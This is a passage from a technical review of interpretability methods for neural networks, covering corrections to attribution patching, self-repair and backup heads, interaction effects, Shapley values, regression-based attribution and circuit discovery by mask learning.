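Exact patching of one position would also give it little credit. GIM therefore estimates something slightly different from the effect of a single patch, which probably matters for the comparisons below.

### Tracing the error to the rest of the network

In the invented network, the estimate for F is wrong, even though F is linear, because G squares its input. Zhang and Wang found that trained language models behave similarly. They compared the curvature of individual neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the output measure, which reflects everything after the neuron. In three model families, the two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature left errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

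Their solution is to add the second term of the Taylor formula, using the curvature of the whole downstream network:

corrected effect = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

For F, the curvature is 2 and the change is −2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Adding it to −14 gives −10, which is the exact effect because this network contains nothing more complicated than a square. With long lists of activations, the full table of second derivatives would be far too large to compute. Zhang and Wang need only the curvature in the direction of the patch, which they get by differentiating the gradient. This requires one extra backward pass, and the calculation took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

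The size of the correction also indicates whether to trust the original estimate. The reliability score is

reliability score = |½ × curvature × change²| / |gradient × change|

Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. For F, the score is 4/14, or about 0.29. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better once Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects. A researcher can therefore use it to decide which components to correct. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only components with scores of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

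The second-order correction can increase the error if the patch is large. Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−a) and a goes from 0 to 3, so the true change is 0.95. The gradient alone gives an estimate of 3. The correction subtracts 4.5, giving −1.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true change. To reduce this error, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. Five steps give 0.88 in this example. In general, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

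They tested this on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects in each case. The table gives the average error for those heads as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The integrated gradients here move one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
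| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too slow |

For Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, five steps removed 82% of the error. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on this model with one GPU. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were too large, and five steps brought it only slightly below the original level.

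The results for factual prompts are much weaker. In all five models tested, the five-step error remained between 32% and 64%. Integrated gradients did no better where Zhang and Wang could run them, even though in theory they should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 raised their error from 17.26% to 18.47%. Part of the remaining error therefore probably comes from something other than curvature or too few steps.

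Still, the correction can change which heads a researcher notices. Head 4.11, part of the hand-built IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, has the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was far above the threshold, so the researchers would have known to check it.

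### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

The choice of test matters when evaluating GIM. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of the five most important heads less accurately than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM identified 24.4% of the top five heads, compared with 46.2% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang do not count this against GIM, because its purpose is to find edges that make up a faithful circuit. They conclude that estimating each component's effect accurately and finding a faithful circuit are different goals.

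A method's measured accuracy depends on which components we count. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error across all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but raised the error for the five most important heads from 68.65% to 75.07%.

EAP-IG supports the same conclusion, since it finds more faithful circuits than EAP without consistently estimating effects more accurately. Exact effects don't guarantee the best circuit either. On a task where the model names the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges using EAP-IG with KL divergence, while circuits based on exact patching fell short of full faithfulness. Exact patching scores one edge at a time, but faithfulness depends on how the edges work together. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer, which would improve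 the circuit's performance but make it a worse description of the model.

Sharing components with a faithful circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful either. The circuits for word categories and for countries and capitals had a node overlap of 0.58, so 58% of the components in at least one of the circuits were in both. The word-category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on word categories.

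More accurate scores often lead to more faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang used their five-step correction to build circuits in six settings from the MIB benchmark. In five, the circuits did better than those from EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures of faithfulness. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where the correction cut the error for the top heads from 16.53% to 6.58%, but the circuits were slightly less faithful than those from uncorrected EAP on one of the two measures.

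### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

Patching a component exactly gives its true effect, which shows how far off the gradient estimate was. In Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues use these errors to correct the estimates for components they have not patched. The method relies on many components' errors having the same sign on a single prompt, and on a given component's estimate tending to be wrong in the same way across prompts for the same task.

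For a single prompt, Guided-AP works as follows:

1. Estimate all effects by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch a small random sample from each group, and subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every component not yet patched.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

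The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 4, the median is −0.2, which is close to most of the errors. The mean is 0.64, which would shift most estimates in the wrong direction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the median did better than the mean in all nine settings.

Most of these tests took exact measurements of 256 neurons per layer, out of 14,336 in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison method used the same running time to patch more of the components with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where Zhang and colleagues measured 1% of the neurons in each layer.

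The sample must be random. When the correction instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, it made the results worse in eight of nine settings, because those components are not typical of the rest.

The practical gain is smaller than the percentages suggest. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's remaining error was about 1% of the total effect, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The time saved also depends on the task. Guided-AP reached 1% error on IOI 7.9 times as fast as patching more components did. It did not reach 1% error on factual completion, and patching more components was faster on subject–verb agreement.

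To estimate each component's average effect over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measure the average error of its estimates on a set of calibration prompts and add that error to its average estimate on new prompts. They tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any exact patching on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements directly as the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates.

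Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues expect the calibration to save as much computation as it uses after between 500 and 2,700 prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error of the averages by 52%, and on subject–verb agreement they could not establish any benefit. The correction may have failed because they patched heads on the calibration prompts where the estimates were largest, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on the others.

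## Backups and interactions between components

Gradient methods estimate the effect that exact patching would measure for each component separately. But even the exact separate effects don't determine the effect of changing two components together. The separate effects are guaranteed to add up only if the later computation combines the two outputs linearly and neither component changes the other's output, and trained networks rarely meet both conditions.

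### Two rock-throwers

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, philosophers call the breaking overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time makes it seem that neither mattered.

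Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses this example to explain how ablation can miss components. Mueller writes that in preemption, ablation finds the component that acts first and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup does the job less well than the first component, but if the backup does it equally well, ablation misses both.

To detect such cases, we need to overwrite both components together. Let Y be the output, with brackets saying which components we overwrote:

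interaction = Y(both) − Y(first) − Y(second) + Y(neither)

The interaction is zero when the separate effects add up. For noising, the two gates from the earlier discussion of patching give opposite signs:

| Gate | Y(neither) | Y(first) | Y(second) | Y(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The damage from overwriting both components equals the sum of the separate damages minus the interaction. If the interaction is negative, the components matter more together than the sum of their separate scores. In the bottle example, the interaction is −1 whether the rocks hit together or one after the other, so the formula can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

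### The backup name movers

GPT-2 small's logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, even though these heads write the answer to the output. The eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the output are the backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the repeated name.

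*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment with different prompts and settings. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, as expected if the backups can replace the name movers.

The word "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's total effect with and without the name movers. Removing the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, all of which resemble name movers, changed by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues chose the heads by direct effect rather than total effect, which may explain some of the disagreement.

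### Self-repair in other models

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and studied whole layers instead of heads. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output from 15 other prompts. They recorded the change in the logit of the model's top answer and every layer's direct effect on that logit before and after the replacement.

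Removing a layer usually reduced the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers lost its input too. After the removal of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

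*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. It measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

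Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search can still find most important components when repair is incomplete, because a few components matter far more than the rest. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks, where repair may be complete.

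### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair needs no other component to respond at all. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which makes every other contribution larger after the division. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no later components to influence,

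change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The amount depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank on 91% under resampling and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

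Other repair comes from later components that normally cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. The net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. The interaction is also negative:

0 − 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7

The first 0 is the output with both the head and the neuron overwritten, the second 0 is the output without the head, and the 1 is the output without the neuron. The interaction in an OR gate has the same sign, although this neuron could never replace the head.

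Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in several models. In Llama-7B, they looked at the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons on the tokens where a chosen head had the largest direct effect. The most helpful neuron made up at least 10% of that effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that helped differed from prompt to prompt.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that most apparent backups are this kind of standing opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, rather than just removing it. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at −1 they had their values for the opposite statement, and at 0 they were halfway between.

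A component that switches on only when the signal disappears should contribute the same amount until λ gets low enough, then suddenly contribute more. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the component counteracts the signal. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of the response range. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

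This is good evidence against sudden switching in these models, but the main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions to test by whether they promote or suppress truth-related words, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that even without intervention, layers in five of seven model families tend to partly reverse what the layer just before them added to the residual stream. The correction grew with the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. But GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers.

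Both kinds of repair may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, while the backup response grew. In a second experiment, the researchers removed only what the retrieval heads sent directly to chosen later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed copying less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The suppressing heads' constant opposition to the retrieval heads' output explains the drop in suppression well, but the backup heads must depend on some other change in the network.

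It is less clear why training produces backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, but Chinchilla developed backups without it, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that the residual stream holds a draft answer, which each layer improves. If an early head fails to do its job, the signal that triggers that job remains in the stream for a later head. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups, so at best the idea explains some kinds of head.

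### Interactions hidden in patching scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction between a component and the rest of the network follows the same formula, with everything that bypasses the component as the second part. Measured as raw changes in the output,

- noising score = Y(neither) − Y(component)
- denoising score = Y(rest) − Y(both)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves exactly the interaction, so

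noising score = denoising score + interaction

They measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences and corrupted versions with three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had the highest denoising score, 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising score was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher who used only noising would have rated the most capable name mover as a minor component.

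Denoising instead misses the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads. The corrupted sentences contain no repeated name for these heads to detect, so restoring one head alone has almost no effect. Noising ranked all nine heads in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high.

Measuring each component's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which components interact with each other. Every pair, triple and larger group of components can have its own interaction, which makes about 67 million possible interactions for the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

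Overwriting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but overwriting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Overwriting just the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already overwritten. No single score could describe the contribution of these 118 heads, because whether they helped or hurt depended on the state of the circuit.

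Pairs of heads are easier to interpret, though the sign of their interaction can mislead. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect repetition had a positive interaction, as in an AND gate, which makes sense because the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect. But removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, changing its effect from −1.25 to −0.62. Their interaction is −0.63, which is negative, as in an OR gate, even though 10.7 depends on 8.6 and neither head can replace the other.

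### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids testing every combination by starting from a known set of primary components. For each remaining component, it computes

score = size of its effect without the primary set − size of its effect in the intact model

An effect's size is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its normal probability. This uses the whole output distribution, so the method doesn't require the right answer. In an OR gate, the backup's effect goes from 0 to 1 when we remove the primary component, whereas an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0. The paper proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based only on those can distinguish them.

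With the three name movers as the primary set, the method separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941 (0.5 is chance). The best score from the intact model was 0.665, and measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. The improvement depended on removing those particular heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, the average score fell to 0.40.

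They also tested whether the heads they found did the repairing. When they removed the name movers and froze these heads at their normal outputs, performance dropped sharply. Adding the heads to an incomplete IOI circuit roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

The score of 0.941 partly measures agreement with Wang and colleagues' original choice of heads, and a measure closer to their selection method scored higher, at 0.971. The freezing experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their labels. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed circuits better than random heads did. However, the method can find a backup component only after a researcher has found the component it backs up.

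### Causes that never reach the output

Overdetermination is harder to find, because there may be no primary component to remove first. In Mueller's example, either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum on its own, so removing just one barely changes the third neuron's activation. Mueller recommends activating components that are normally inactive as well as removing active ones, and searching over sets of components where possible. Methods that score sets are a way to do the latter.

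It isn't clear how often simultaneous overdetermination happens. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add to each other, which leaves each one detectable. Chen and colleagues' OR-gate connections in GPT-2 small may be examples, but backups could produce the same pattern.

Mueller's other concern is that causal dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a network component can strongly affect an important later component but have no overall effect on the output.

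A search for a circuit can miss the steps that produce one of its components. In Pythia-70M, a circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer-3 feature (a direction in the activations identified by a sparse autoencoder) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit did not include anything that explained how the model computed this feature, because the search had kept only features that affected the final prediction. Mueller ran the search again with the layer-3 feature's activation as the output measure and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

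Including every local dependency would make circuits too large to understand. The second search also found features for citation numbers, which probably reflected the test texts more than the general ability to continue a list. Mueller therefore advises keeping some local dependencies and using varied data to filter out those that matter only for particular inputs.

### What patching one site cannot detect

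Suppose component A feeds component B, and a single number describes each output. Let the clean values be a = 1 and b = 2, and let B normally compute b = 2a. Here are two hypotheses about how the rest of the network uses them:

- Y = a + b
- Y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

If we patch only A, B recomputes, so b − 2a stays at zero. If we patch only B, a − 1 stays at zero. The extra term is zero in both experiments, so patching one component at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses. But if we set A to 0 and hold B at 2, the first hypothesis gives 2 and the second gives 0.

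Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can go undetected in this way. They consider all polynomial hypotheses of degree 3 or less. With two sites connected by linear functions like b = 2a, there are 10 independent terms, and patching one site at a time can determine at most 7 combinations of them. The other 3, or 30%, are undetectable. With five sites, the undetectable share is 40 out of 56, or 71.4%.

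In idealised connections between two sites, A and B, patching one site at a time can miss only polynomial terms of degree 5 or more if B's value depends on A's through a rescaling step, and none if it depends on A's through a softmax. In 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching one site at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of hypotheses in the cubic class, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites together.

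To measure the interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues use a four-point test. It has the same form as the interaction formula, except that when they change only A, they hold B at its clean output:

contrast = Y(A and B changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

In the example above, with both values changed to 0, the contrast is 0 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 0 for the first hypothesis and 0 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 for the second. For the head and the neuron that cancels 0.7 of its output, the contrast is 0 − (−0.7) − 1 + 0.3 = 0, whereas the ordinary interaction was −0.7. The two differ because the four-point test holds B fixed, which excludes the influence of A on B. The test measures only whether their effects on the output add up.

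Applying the test to the four S-inhibition heads and three name movers of the IOI circuit gave a median change of 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. That figure averages over 256 combinations of replacement values. Single combinations could deviate more, with a median worst case of 17.4%. On average, the effects of an S-inhibition head and a name mover on the output were close to additive.

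A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. The stricter criterion was 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, but that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the criterion was looser than it sounds. The planned comparison with control heads, which have no known role in the task, was inconclusive because many of their contrasts were too small to separate reliably from rounding error. The preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

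To check whether the extra runs were necessary, they fitted a cubic model to results from patching one site at a time and used it to predict the four-point contrasts. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. The test fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main connection in the published circuit, in which S-inhibition heads change where the name mover attends and therefore what it writes.

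## Scoring components in sets: random ablations and learned masks

A network has too many pairs and larger groups of components to test them all for interactions. As a compromise, some methods overwrite many components at once, in random or learned sets, and reduce the results to one score per component. The choice of sets largely determines how much credit a component with a backup receives.

### Averaging over every order of removal

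If we overwrite all of a network's components one at a time, how much each one changes the output depends on which others we have already overwritten. A component's Shapley value is the average change from overwriting it, taken over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

There are only two orders in which to overwrite a gate's two inputs, A and B. Both inputs start at 1, and overwriting sets them to 0.

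| Order of removal | A's effect in OR gate | A's effect in AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The same holds for B, so each input gets one half in both gates, and the halves add up to the output of 1. This is fairer than noising one input at a time, which gives the inputs of the OR gate no credit. But the scores no longer show what kind of gate it is, since two inputs that each add 0.5 to the output would get the same scores.

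With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising scores. Those scores differ by the interaction, so the average splits the interaction equally between the components and hides its sign.

Shapley values can credit components that score 0 when ablated alone because a backup does the same job. In a hypothetical circuit, S passes a signal to a name mover N and a backup B, and the output is 1 if S and at least one of N and B are intact. If we overwrite one component at a time, S scores 1 and the others score 0. If we instead overwrite all three in sequence, overwriting S changes the output in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Overwriting N changes the output only if B is already overwritten and S is still intact, which happens in one order, so N gets 1/6, and so does B.

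*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied this to filters in image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide a network's total performance among its components that meets three conditions. A component that never changes the performance of any set must score zero, and two components that are interchangeable in every set must score the same. When measures of performance are added together, a component's scores on them must add up too. Hospitals that cannot share patient data, for example, could each score a network's components on their own patients and then combine the scores.

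These conditions determine only how to divide the total, so a Shapley value still depends on what replaces the overwritten components.

### Sampling the orders

Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, has 17,216 filters before its final layer, so nobody could try every order. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores as follows:

1. Put the filters in a random order.
2. Overwrite them one by one with their average outputs, and record how much each step changes the network's accuracy.
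3. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and count the remaining effects as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each filter.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each average, and keep sampling only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-highest average.

The last step saves effort because the aim is to identify the top 100 filters, so a filter's score doesn't need to be precise once the filter is clearly inside or outside that group. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Stopping early reduced the work by roughly another factor of ten, and it means the scores depend only on networks that can still classify images to some extent.

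In Inception-v3, overwriting the 10 highest-scoring filters reduced test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and overwriting the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Overwriting 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, about twice as many had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance.

Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters on single classes, leaving out those that mattered most to overall accuracy. Overwriting the top 20 filters for "carousel" cut accuracy on carousels to 8%, compared with 40% for filters chosen by conductance. One important filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include such people.

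Negative scores can also identify components that reduce accuracy. A version of SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women. Ghorbani and Zou scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a more balanced set of faces and overwrote those with the most negative scores. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, with little loss on the original test data.

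They expected dropout to spread the work across more filters. In a SqueezeNet trained with dropout, the scores were closer to zero, but overwriting the top 30 filters still destroyed the network's performance.

These experiments are good evidence that the method finds filters that matter as a group, but weaker evidence that any individual score is accurate, because most of the experiments remove many high-scoring filters at once.

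### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

A more direct test of a set of scores is whether they predict the network's output after the removal of a new combination of components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, designed a method around this test. They call it COAR, for component attribution via regression. For a given input, it works like this:

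1. Draw many random sets that each contain a fixed share of the components, such as 5%.
2. Ablate each set and record the network's output.
3. Fit a linear model in which the predicted output is a constant plus the weights of all components still in place.
4. Use each component's weight as its score.

For classifiers, the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Shah and colleagues ablate a component by setting its weights to zero instead of overwriting its activation, though the procedure works with other kinds of ablation. The procedure requires no gradients from the network.

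A redundant component's score depends heavily on the share of components removed. Suppose we ablate each of a gate's two inputs, A and B, independently with probability p. In an OR gate, A affects the output only when B is ablated, so A's fitted weight is p. In an AND gate, A affects the output only when B is present, so its weight is 1 − p. At p = 5%, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, close to the noising scores of 0 and 1. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, both weights equal one half, the Shapley value. COAR usually removes a small share of components, so a component with a good backup still gets little credit.

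Shah and colleagues evaluated the scores by drawing new random sets and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. The table gives the average correlation for new sets the same size as those used for fitting.

| Network and data | Components | Share ablated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
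| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes–no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that the linear model explains less than half of the variation in ResNet-50's output, roughly 42%. But the best alternative, which ablated components one at a time and added up the effects, explained only about 12%, with a correlation of 0.34. COAR also beat the alternatives on a vision transformer with 82,944 components. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.68, when the share of components ablated rose from 10% in the original sets to 15% in the new ones.

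This accuracy takes many runs. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 ablations for ResNet-18, 100,000 for ResNet-50 and 200,000 for GPT-2. On ResNet-18, using a fifth as many ablations reduced the correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65.

The scores are also precise enough for some targeted edits. Shah and colleagues looked for filters in a ResNet-50 with much larger average scores on images of one class, "chain-link fence", than on other images. Ablating eight of them lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held steady. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on data that taught it to associate a small blue square with aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 components raised it to 84%.

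### Training a mask

Random sampling is wasteful when only a few components matter, because most random sets contain few of them. Mask learning uses training to look for useful sets. Each component or edge gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, and the network runs with

z × own activation + (1 − z) × replacement

The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the mask, to minimise

loss = change in the network's output + penalty for keeping too many parts

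The first term, often the KL divergence from the full model, preserves the behaviour. Without the second, the best mask would simply keep everything.

Each part must be either in a circuit or out of it, which makes training difficult. If z jumps from 0 to 1 when an underlying number passes a threshold, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. If z can take any value, training may settle on one such as 0.5, which does not correspond to any circuit.

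A common solution is to draw each z from a hard concrete distribution, which training can shift toward 0 or 1. Each draw starts with a random number between 0 and 1, stretches that range to span −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Original numbers below about 0.08 become exactly 0, and those above about 0.92 become exactly 1. The draws in between provide gradients. After training, a threshold turns the mask into a circuit.

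Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues applied this method to edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), replacing the value carried by a removed edge with the value from a matched corrupted prompt. Their sparsity penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during training. They also gave each component its own mask, so that training can remove all of its outgoing edges at once, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

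The main drawback of edge masks is that they use more memory. In a normal transformer, every component reads from the same residual stream, but edge masks give each one a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store those outputs separately.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. With 200 examples and circuits of similar size, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Edge pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours and edge attribution patching 21 seconds. Bhaskar and colleagues also used edge pruning to recover the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known instructions.

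They then tried the method on CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 3.9 million edges, using 32 data-centre GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly, close to the full model's 89.25%. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism either way. But a circuit with hundreds of edges is still hard for a person to understand.

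### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling is another way to get gradients through on-off choices. Each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On each input, the method keeps the edge's normal value, replaces it or, with probability θ(1 − θ), mixes the normal and replacement values in a random proportion. It therefore mixes uncertain edges more often, 25% of the time when θ is 0.5 but only 9% of the time when θ is 0.9.

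Only the mixed cases provide gradients for the edge. Because every proportion is equally likely, the average slope equals the change in loss between overwriting the edge and keeping it, as with integrated gradients. The other edges vary between samples, so θ reflects the edge's effect in many circuits.

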